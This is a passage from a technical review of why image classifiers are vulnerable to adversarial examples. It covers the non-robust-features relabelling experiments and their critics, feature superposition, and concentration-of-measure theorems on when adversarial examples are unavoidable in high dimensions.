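In high dimensions, a faint pattern can be reliable evidence of an image's class. Suppose images of one class are one brightness step brighter than average in some coordinates and one step darker in the others, and images of the other class have the opposite pattern. Every coordinate also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 steps. A classifier can add the coordinates that are brighter in the first class and subtract the rest. The pattern's contribution to this total grows in proportion to d, the number of coordinates, while the random part grows only in proportion to √d.

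| d | Accuracy of the sum |
|---|---|
| 3 | 53% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 3,072 | 98.5% |
| 150,528 | practically 100% |

Changing every coordinate by two steps turns one class's pattern into the other's, whatever the number of dimensions d. Extra dimensions make the pattern better evidence of the class, but no harder to reverse for an attacker whose limit applies to each coordinate separately. The example assumes that coordinates vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in photographs vary together, so only an experiment can show whether real images contain such patterns.

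### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues looked for non-robust features in CIFAR-10 and in a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and use PGD to change the image slightly until the network gives that answer.
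3. Label the changed image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the changed images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unmodified images with their correct labels.

The changes had an L2 distance of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each coordinate by about 2.3 brightness steps. In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked the target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so they labeled every cat "deer" and every dog "frog".

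| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result surprised people because the new training sets look useless. In the next-class version, every label looks wrong to a person. Someone who learned from those pictures would call every cat a deer and get every test image wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gave the next class for only 16.2% of them. It must have learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned must also apply to unmodified photographs.

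Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the next-class version with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features. This time the new network learned what a person would have, giving the next class for 65.5% of the test images and the correct class for 5.8%.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* also describes an attempt to filter non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. For each training image, the researchers started from another image chosen at random and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same internal values for both. The adjusted image kept the training image's label. Any feature that the network ignored came from the random starting image, so it had no connection with the label.

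| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy, L2 distance of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, filtered images | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |

Ordinary training on the original and filtered images gave very different robust accuracy, even though both sets of images have 3,072 dimensions, so dimension alone cannot explain the difference. However, the effect of the filtered images comes from the adversarially trained network that guided the filtering, and training on them reproduced only part of that network's robustness. At an L2 distance of 0.5, the network trained on filtered images had a robust accuracy of 21.9%, compared with 70.9% for the adversarially trained one.

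### Why attacks carry over to other networks

If non-robust features are in the data, networks trained on similar photographs are likely to pick up similar ones, even if their architectures differ. A perturbation that reverses these features for one network then reverses them for the others too. This could explain how Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial systems with perturbations they had computed on public versions of CLIP.

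To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on the next-class images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled networks of that architecture trained on ordinary images. Five architectures are a small sample, and those similar to the ResNet-50 might both learn better from the next-class images and be fooled more often for some other reason.

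Stronger evidence came from a critic, Nakkiran (2019), who designed an attack in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that avoids whatever networks have in common. Each step pushes the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the right one. Those ten were trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Nakkiran then tested the resulting images on a newly trained network and repeated the next-class experiment with them. The table gives the results for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

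| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a fresh network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelling: new network gives the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelling: new network gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but they hardly ever transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real images. They are "bugs", or errors specific to one network. Such errors must be common, since the attack found one for nearly every image. The experiment still supports the proposed explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer also did not carry useful features.

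The online journal Distill published Nakkiran's article in August 2019 as one of six comments on the original paper. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran's results do not contradict their actual claim, which was that fixing a network's errors will not be enough because the network would still rely on features that are useful and easy to reverse.

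They do weaken the claim that a new network follows the perturbations more often than the visible content. That was the result in the original experiment, but in Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary PGD, the network followed the perturbations 23.7% of the time and the visible content 40.4%. With an L2 limit of 2.5, it again followed the perturbations more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%. The result evidently depends on the details of the attack and the training.

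Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable when the data contain no fragile pattern. The network had to tell white images (pixel values near 1) from black ones (near -1). Every pixel varied slightly at random, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer for almost every test image. To fit a white image labelled "black", the network has to distinguish it from other white images by its random variation, which makes its answers sensitive to tiny differences. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

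*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

### Other readings of the experiment

Part of the accuracy in the random-target version comes from robust features, which the attack shifts slightly towards the target class. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and -1 for dogs. After random relabelling it has no connection with the new labels, but an attack towards "cat" raises it slightly and an attack towards "dog" lowers it. A network can learn from that small difference. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said it was one reason for the next-class version. In that version, the visible features point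 strongly to the wrong class, and the attack's slight changes cannot reverse them.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network trained on images that were all mislabelled did well on correctly labelled test images, even though the training images had not been perturbed. Wallace therefore regards the relabelling experiment as one case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this works because the errors reveal the features the first model relied on. If a mediocre model calls a horse on grass a "frog", the next model learns from that label that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. On this reading, the new network copies the first one's features, and it does well on real images only because those features predict the label.

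The formal definition drew criticism too. Nakkiran considers it vacuous because every data set has non-robust features under it. Mixing a robust feature with something fragile and unrelated to the label produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs such a mixture. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows these mixtures, but argued that they cannot explain the next-class result. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so the useful part would still be paired with the wrong label and the new network would fail on real images.

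Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features useful because they help predict labels, the only use they tested. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenged this definition by trying the features in three training methods that do not use labels: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts; and diffusion, in which it learns to generate images by removing noise. The features were of little use in any of them, and the paper calls them shortcuts that depend on the type of training. This result makes it harder to see non-robust features simply as a property of the data. However, the features tested came from networks trained on labels, so they may have suited label prediction from the start.

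It is also unclear what the patterns are. They could be accidents of how people collected a data set, unrelated to the objects in it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes instead that many of the patterns correspond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that relies heavily on a few pixels of whisker would be accurate on ordinary photographs but easy to fool.

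### Features that share directions

Researchers have recently looked for the cause in how networks store features. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and many features correspond to a direction in the space of those lists. A layer that computes 512 numbers has room for only 512 exactly perpendicular directions. If the network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. This can work because most features are absent from any one image, and a high-dimensional space has room for very many nearly perpendicular directions.

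Features interfere with each other when their directions are not perpendicular. If all directions have length 1, the network's reading for a feature equals that feature's true strength plus a contribution from every other active feature. Each contribution is the other feature's strength times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In a layer of 512 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.044 in size. Suppose 200 other features are each active at a tenth of full strength. If their contributions have random signs, they mostly cancel and shift the reading by about 0.06. If an attacker gives all the contributions the same sign, they shift it by 0.88, nearly as much as the feature itself would at full strength.

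The arithmetic resembles the sum over pixels, in which a network becomes more vulnerable as the input dimension d grows. With superposition, however, vulnerability depends on the number of features per dimension of an internal layer, so a wider layer should make the network less vulnerable if the number of features stays the same.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more of the features when they are rarer, which increases superposition. The networks generally became more vulnerable as superposition increased, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that perturbations look like noise because an attack changes many features that have nothing in common except that they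 overlap with the target.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a more tightly controlled test, using an artificial task in which the right answer is known after any change to the input. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the right label is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass everything through a narrow layer. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer but not the right answer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table shows robust accuracy as the number of classes per dimension rises.

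| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but that cannot explain the whole pattern. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

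Stevinson and colleagues could also control how often attacks transferred between networks by changing the correlations in the inputs. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When pairs of classes were correlated, 33% transferred. When all the classes were correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues also attribute transfer to networks learning from similar data, but the explanation from Stevinson and colleagues does not require the data to contain any fragile evidence.

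The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Gorton and Lewis compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to approximate a layer's numbers as a combination of a few features. The approximation was more accurate for the adversarially trained versions, which suggests that they have less superposition. The same result would occur if adversarial training simply removed non-robust features and left fewer to store. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability.

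Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores of CIFAR-10 classifiers. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the overlap was much smaller and the correlation fell to 0.16. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, calls this evidence less direct than the evidence from the artificial task, and points out that a formula for the best attack does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

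The widest layer also failed to protect the classifiers. Under attacks of up to 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as a sign that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and otherwise damaged images did improve with width. But removing most of the overlap between the class directions should have helped far more if that overlap were the main reason these classifiers fail. Superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, may still matter. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that other causes may dominate elsewhere.

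## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

The explanations so far depend on how people build and train networks, so a better design or training method might avoid the problem. In 2018, several groups proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, adversarial examples exist for classifiers of any design once the dimension is high enough. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set holding at least half the volume.

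### A half sphere and a narrow band

If we extend the northern half of the surface of a ball with radius 1 past the equator by a band of width 0.05, measured along the surface, the extended half leaves out 47.5% of the surface on an ordinary globe (d = 3). At d = 3,072, it leaves out less than 1.4%.

| d | Share of the sphere left out, approximately |
|---|---|
| 3 | 47.5% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 31% |
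| 3,072 | 0.3% |
| 150,528 | less than 10^-80 |

A point's height above or below the equator is one of its d coordinates, so its size is typically about 1/√d, like the cosine of the angle between two random directions. At d = 3,072 that is 0.018. A band 0.05 wide is nearly three times that, so few points lie more than 0.05 south of the equator.

The proofs use the fact that, for every d, a band of width s leaves out at most √(π/8) × exp(-(d - 1)s²/2) of the surface. The 1.4% limit comes from setting d = 3,072 and s = 0.05, which gives 1.35%.

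According to the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, if a set covers at least half the surface, widening it by any distance makes it cover at least as much as a half sphere widened by the same distance. This holds even if the set is split into thousands of scattered pieces. Scattered pieces with the same total area as a half sphere have more boundary, so they gain more area when widened.

Two random points on the unit sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so a move of 0.05 is about 3.5% of that distance. In the cube, an 8/255 change is 7.7% of the typical distance between two random points.

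### The sphere theorem

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned this geometry into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose every input is a point on the unit sphere and the classifier labels at most half of the sphere "cat". The proof has four steps:

1. The points that the classifier does not label "cat" cover at least half the sphere.
2. Widen this set by a distance s. It now covers all but at most √(π/8) × exp(-(d - 1)s²/2) of the sphere.
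3. The points still left out are the safe ones. The classifier labels them "cat", and no change of size s or less gives them another label.
4. Real cats may be more common among the safe points than elsewhere. Let V be the highest density of cats anywhere on the sphere, divided by the density they would have if they were spread evenly. The chance that a random cat is safe is then at most V times the share of safe points.

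The probability that a random cat image is mislabelled, either as it is or after a change of at most s, is therefore at least 1 - V × √(π/8) × exp(-(d - 1)s²/2). The proof does not depend on the shape of the "cat" region, so the result holds whether the classifier is a neural network, a decision tree or a person.

At d = 3,072 and s = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that at least 98.7% of cats are vulnerable if they are spread evenly (V = 1). If cats are ten times as dense in some places (V = 10), the guarantee falls to 86.5%, and at V = 74 it disappears. Doubling s to 0.1 raises that limit to about V = 7 million.

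The theorem applies to every way of labelling the sphere, including the correct one. If every point has a correct label and no more than half of the sphere is correctly labelled "cat", then nearly every cat is within 0.05 of something that is not a cat. A perfect classifier changes its answer between those two points because the correct label changes. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point that is given a label other than the original class as an adversarial example, so their theorem does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. If small changes to photographs almost never turn a cat into something else, photographs can't be spread out in the way the theorem requires.

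### From the sphere to the cube

Images with coordinates between 0 and 1 fill a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for it. Let U be the highest density of the class in the cube, where an even spread has a density of 1. If the classifier gives the class at most half of the cube, a random member of the class is mislabelled, either as it is or after a change with an L2 distance of at most s, with a probability of at least

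1 - U × exp(-πs²) / (2πs).

The theorem printed in their paper has exp(-2πs²) instead, but Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) noticed in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the proof supports only the weaker exponent. The difference is large but does not alter the conclusion. For an 8/255 change in every coordinate at d = 3,072, s is 1.74. If the class is spread evenly, the corrected formula leaves at most seven safe images in a million, and the printed one would leave at most five in ten billion.

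The dimension d does not appear in the formula, but it matters because a change with a fixed MSE has a larger L2 distance in a larger image. For an 8/255 change at d = 150,528, the share of safe images is at most about 10^-204.

The theorem guarantees very little for the L-infinity distance, which the standard CIFAR-10 tests use. Suppose a classifier uses only one coordinate and outputs "cat" if it is above one half. An 8/255 change can flip the output only if that coordinate is already within 8/255 of one half, which is true of about 6% of random images. The other 94% are safe in any dimension. Under an L2 limit of 1.74, however, every image can be flipped, because changing that coordinate by at most about 0.5 is enough. The adversarial example that the L2 theorem guarantees may therefore differ from the original image by a conspicuous change to a single pixel.

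Shafahi and colleagues point out that the L-infinity guarantee of vulnerability is stronger when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, the classifier assigns at least one of them no more than a thousandth of the cube. It can label all images of that class correctly only if their peak density is at least 1,000. If the peak density is exactly 1,000, the researchers' sharper formula guarantees that about 12% of the class is vulnerable at 4/255.

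### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which the right answer is always known. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Their attack moves a point only along its own sphere, so its true class cannot change.

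At d = 500, a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In similar tests with 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack found no errors after enough training, although it may have missed some.

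Gilmer and colleagues then proved that if any classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 - μ)/√d. This is the distance formula for errors in noise, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The average distance is greatest when all the errors lie in one cap around a pole. In high dimensions, even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are.

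| Error rate | Largest average distance, d = 500 | Largest average distance, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only about doubles the distance.

To see how close real networks come to this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks at d = 500, using three architectures and five training set sizes. At several points during training, they measured the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error. The distance was always close to the largest possible for the measured error rate, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. For a few networks, the distance seemed slightly above the limit, which Gilmer and colleagues attribute to measurement noise. The comparison includes only networks that still made enough errors to show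 up in a random sample of a million points.

These networks' errors were already almost as well placed as possible, so the networks could become more robust only by making fewer errors. A network that made none would have no adversarial examples. One of the architectures, the quadratic network, squares the values in its hidden layer, so its decision boundary is a stretched sphere. It compares the sum of aᵢzᵢ² with 1, where the zᵢ are the point's 500 coordinates after a suitable rotation and the aᵢ are learned numbers. It makes no errors if every aᵢ is between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned numbers in this range and had no adversarial examples.

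When the network was trained on only a million points, well over half of the 500 numbers aᵢ were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was at most one in a hundred billion. On a random point, all the coordinates have similar squares, so the sum is close to the average of the aᵢ, which was inside the range. The errors in the individual aᵢ cancel, just as random pixel changes cancel in a weighted sum. An attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards an axis whose aᵢ is outside the range.

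The limit does not carry over to handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. The set is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to a direction in which the digits vary most. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to the network's nearest error was only 1.3. Geometry therefore does not rule out a far more robust classifier with about the same accuracy. Adversarial training has improved robustness on MNIST even though the error rate did not fall.

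### Concentrated data in general

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from spheres to any concentrated distribution of inputs. A distribution is concentrated if slightly widening any set that holds at least half of the inputs leaves only a small share outside it. The classifier must already get some inputs wrong, and an attack succeeds if it moves an input to a point that the classifier gets wrong.

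The proof applies concentration twice. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, and widening any set that holds at least half the inputs by a distance b leaves out less than 1% of all inputs. Then at least half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, more than half would be farther than b from every error, and widening that set by b would reach more than 99% of inputs. It would then reach some errors, which contradicts the set being farther than b from all of them. Widening the set of inputs within b of an error by another b therefore reaches more than 99% of inputs, all within 2b of an error. On the unit sphere at d = 3,072, b is about 0.052, so nearly every input is within 0.104 of an error.

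Mahloujifar and colleagues list many concentrated spaces, including the sphere, the cube and the normal distribution. Another is any distribution with independent coordinates, when distance is the number of coordinates changed. With d = 3,072 coordinates, if a classifier gets 1% of such inputs wrong, an attacker who can set about 170 coordinates to any possible values can make it fail on 99% of them. The coordinates of photographs are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs are concentrated.

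### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses an assumption closer to how realistic images can arise. The paper supposes that a generator, such as a neural network trained to produce pictures, turns k independent normal random numbers into an image. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change in the numbers changes the image only slightly. In the simplest case, moving the numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L × t, where L is a constant.

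The isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution then applies to the list of random numbers. If no single label covers more than half of the generated pictures, most lists are close to one whose picture gets a different label. Because the generator is smooth, the two pictures are also close, and at least 83% of the pictures are within 2L of one with a different label.

If we scale the pictures so that their typical L2 length is about √k, a change of 2L is a fraction 2L/√k of that length. With L = 1, this is 20% for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. For a given L, the fraction depends on k, the number of random inputs the generator uses, and not on the number of pixels. Enlarging the pictures therefore does not make them more vulnerable if k stays the same.

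Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi compared their limit with real classifiers, using a generator with k = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the size of change that is enough to flip the classification of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of an image's typical L2 length.

| | Any change | Only changes to other generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit for any classifier | 10% | 10% |
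| Ordinary Wide ResNet | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 0.83% |

A Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, fails at changes 500 times smaller than the limit with ordinary training and 50 times smaller with adversarial training. The theorem is consistent with these failures but does not explain why they occur at such small distances. Some of the weakness is avoidable. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved that replacing every input with the nearest generated picture before classifying it guarantees at least half the robustness in the last column. That would raise the ordinary network's robustness from 0.02% to about 0.3%.

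Their result may also explain why attacks transfer. If two classifiers rarely disagree on generated pictures, a single small change fools both on nearly as many pictures as it would fool one.

The argument applies to any classifier, including a person. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi recognised that if people are robust to very small changes, then photographs do not come from a smooth generator with a very large k, because such changes would then alter people's answers too. Human robustness is compatible with a smooth generator with k = 100, because a change of 10% can be large enough to notice. The theorem limits only the size of a change and does not establish whether people can see it.

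### What each theorem counts as an attack

The four results differ in their assumptions and in what counts as success.

| Result | Data | Classifier | An attack succeeds if the new label differs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Sphere or cube, with a limit on how dense a class can be | Gives the class at most half of the space | The original input's true class |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over two concentric spheres | Makes some errors | The changed input's true class |
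| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Makes some errors | The changed input's true class |
| Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi | Pictures from a smooth generator | Gives no label to more than half of the pictures | The classifier's label for the original |

A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples if an attack succeeds only when the changed input is mislabeled. It can have them under the other two definitions, because those also count changes that alter the input's true class. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note, the definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier if small changes almost never alter the true class. The theorems do not prove that this condition holds.

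### Classes packed into a tiny volume

The cube theorem gives no guarantee for a class that is dense enough. In high dimensions, a class only has to be slightly concentrated to reach that density, because shrinking a cube slightly along every axis removes nearly all its volume. A class spread evenly over a smaller cube with edge a has a density of U = 1/a^d. For an 8/255 change, the guarantee disappears once the smaller cube spans no more than 99.6% of each axis at d = 3,072, or 99.7% at d = 150,528.

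A class can be vulnerable even when the guarantee is empty, because the guarantee relies on peak density, which is a crude measure of how a class is spread. Shrinking the whole cube to 99.6% of its size moves no image by more than about 0.2. Images in the smaller cube are therefore almost as close to the decision boundary as images spread through the whole cube, and nearly all of them are still vulnerable to a change of 1.74.

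The clusters in the section on distance, with noise of 0.1 in every coordinate, are a different case. For a class made up of one such cluster, the theorem does not guarantee adversarial examples unless the MSE of the change exceeds about 0.44, which is more than the MSE of 0.17 between two random images in the cube. Such a class can be safe from changes of 8/255, because they cover only about a sixth of the distance to the surface midway to another cluster.

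Whether a robust classifier can exist therefore depends on how tightly each class is packed and how far apart the classes are. Pal and colleagues proved that one can exist only if at least one class has most of its members in a volume that shrinks exponentially as d grows. This condition is not sufficient, since two tightly packed classes can still lie next to each other. Pal and colleagues also proved that robustness is possible if the classes are separated as well. Building on this work, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found such packing in two collections of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures, which weakens the case for applying the theorems about unavoidable adversarial examples to photographs.

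Shafahi and colleagues recognized that real images might lie on a surface with no volume, which would make U infinite. They suggested adding a little random noise to each pixel, so that the data fill some volume, and then looking for adversarial examples near the noisy images. The theorem then applies in principle, but the density may still be far too high for a useful guarantee. They also considered letting a classifier answer "don't know" for most of the cube. The theorem would then no longer guarantee a wrong answer, though an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region.

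### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension d by b². With b = 2, d rises from 784 to 3,136. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way became much easier to fool as the images grew, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same with enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. Shafahi and colleagues nevertheless did not conclude that dimension was the cause.

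However, Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier is equally robust at every image size if the limit on the L2 distance grows in proportion to b. If an attack works on a small digit, copying each pixel's change to its whole block produces an attack on the large digit with b times the L2 distance. Conversely, a classifier for large digits can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for small ones. Averaging reduces the L2 distance of any change by at least a factor of b. The L2 length of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the limit stays the same relative to the image, and the limit on the MSE does not change.

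Adversarially trained classifiers behaved as this theorem predicts. The range of L2 distances they withstood doubled when the images grew from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 by 112. Their accuracy also fell quite suddenly beyond a certain distance, as one would expect from the cube theorem. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these classifiers were near the best possible robustness, but the accuracy curves alone cannot prove it.

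Another comparison kept the dimension nearly fixed and changed the data. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions and CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the images. Neighbouring pixels in the enlarged digits are almost always the same, so the digits are concentrated in a small part of the cube, while CIFAR-10 pictures vary in many more ways. They conclude that the data distribution, rather than dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

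The experiment with enlarged digits supports half of this conclusion by showing that more coordinates need not make a problem harder, at least when the extra ones only repeat the others. The comparison with CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence for the other half, because its classes are also harder to tell apart and classifiers make more mistakes on its unaltered pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive because copied pixels are a simple case. Real photographs, unlike the enlarged digits, gain detail at higher resolution.

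Shafahi and colleagues conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures the size of a change. Nobody knows the distribution of real photographs well enough to calculate this limit for them.

### Why the examples are easy to find

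Proving that an error exists near an image doesn't provide a way to find it. An attacker can't search every direction in 3,072 dimensions, but a single gradient calculation is often enough to find an error. Montanari and Wu (2022) make this point against the arguments from concentration in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. They also cite a proof that learning a robust classifier can be computationally hard. In such cases, a robust classifier might exist that no one can train, and theorems about existence would not reveal this.

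*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at most as a fixed power of the dimension. The attacks work even if the classifier's original error rate is quite low, but they assume that the input's coordinates are independent, which is unrealistic for photographs.

Montanari and Wu instead made an assumption about the classifier. They studied fully connected networks with random weights, as they are before training, and allowed any fixed input with an L2 length of √d. The label is the sign of the network's single output. They proved that one step along the gradient, in the direction that moves the output towards zero, flips the sign with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, while the step becomes vanishingly small relative to the input.

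With the usual scaling of the weights, the output and the length of its gradient both have a typical size of about 1, whatever the dimension. If the output changes at a steady rate along the gradient, a step of a few units is enough to reverse its sign. The input's length is √d, which is 55 at d = 3,072 and 388 at d = 150,528. The ratio of the input's length to the step's length therefore grows as √d, the same growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived for untrained networks.

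The hard part is proving that the output changes steadily, since the gradient depends on the same weights as the output. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in every direction around the input, which required limits on the width of its layers. Montanari and Wu needed this only along the gradient. Passing one input through the network reveals only a small part of what the random weights do to other inputs, and the rest can be treated as newly drawn random numbers. Their result therefore holds for layers of any width, provided the width grows with d, and for a wide range of units besides ReLUs.

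Image classifiers are usually convolutional, and recent work covers random convolutional networks too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for such networks of any fixed depth and any width. The proof again uses concentration, but among the rotations of d-dimensional space instead of among images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples at an L2 distance of roughly the input's length divided by √d, which is essentially the smallest possible. This result requires that the layers do not widen too much from one to the next.

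These theorems hold for any fixed input, without any assumption about how images are distributed. But they apply to networks with random weights, which nobody uses to classify photographs, and training could in principle remove the weakness. Montanari and Wu mention a result for trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it covers only training sets of up to about √d examples. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, that is about 55 images, and the actual training set has 50,000.

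## Whether real images fit the theorems, and what higher resolution does

Researchers have studied whether the theorems about arbitrary classifiers apply to photographs in three ways. They have derived what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists, estimated how concentrated small pictures are, and attacked networks trained on the same photographs at several resolutions.

### The condition for a robust classifier

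Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take a ball of radius 1 as the space of inputs and keep the data away from its surface. Suppose a classifier fails on at most a share δ of inputs when an attacker may make any change with an L2 distance of up to ε. They proved that at least one class then has a set S with

q(S) ≥ 1 - δ and Vol(S) ≤ C × exp(-εd).

Here q(S) is the share of the class in S, Vol(S) is the volume of S, and C is the volume of the class's decision region. In words, nearly all of the class fits into a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as d grows.

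The proof assumes that, under attack, the classifier fails on at most a fraction δ of a class. The images it still classifies correctly must lie more than ε inside the decision region, because an attacker could push any others out. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality, which sets a minimum on how much a set's volume grows when the set is expanded, implies that this deeper part holds at most (1 - ε)^d of the region's volume in d dimensions. For ε = 0.1, this upper limit is 73% of the volume in three dimensions and a fraction of about 10^-141 in 3,072 dimensions.

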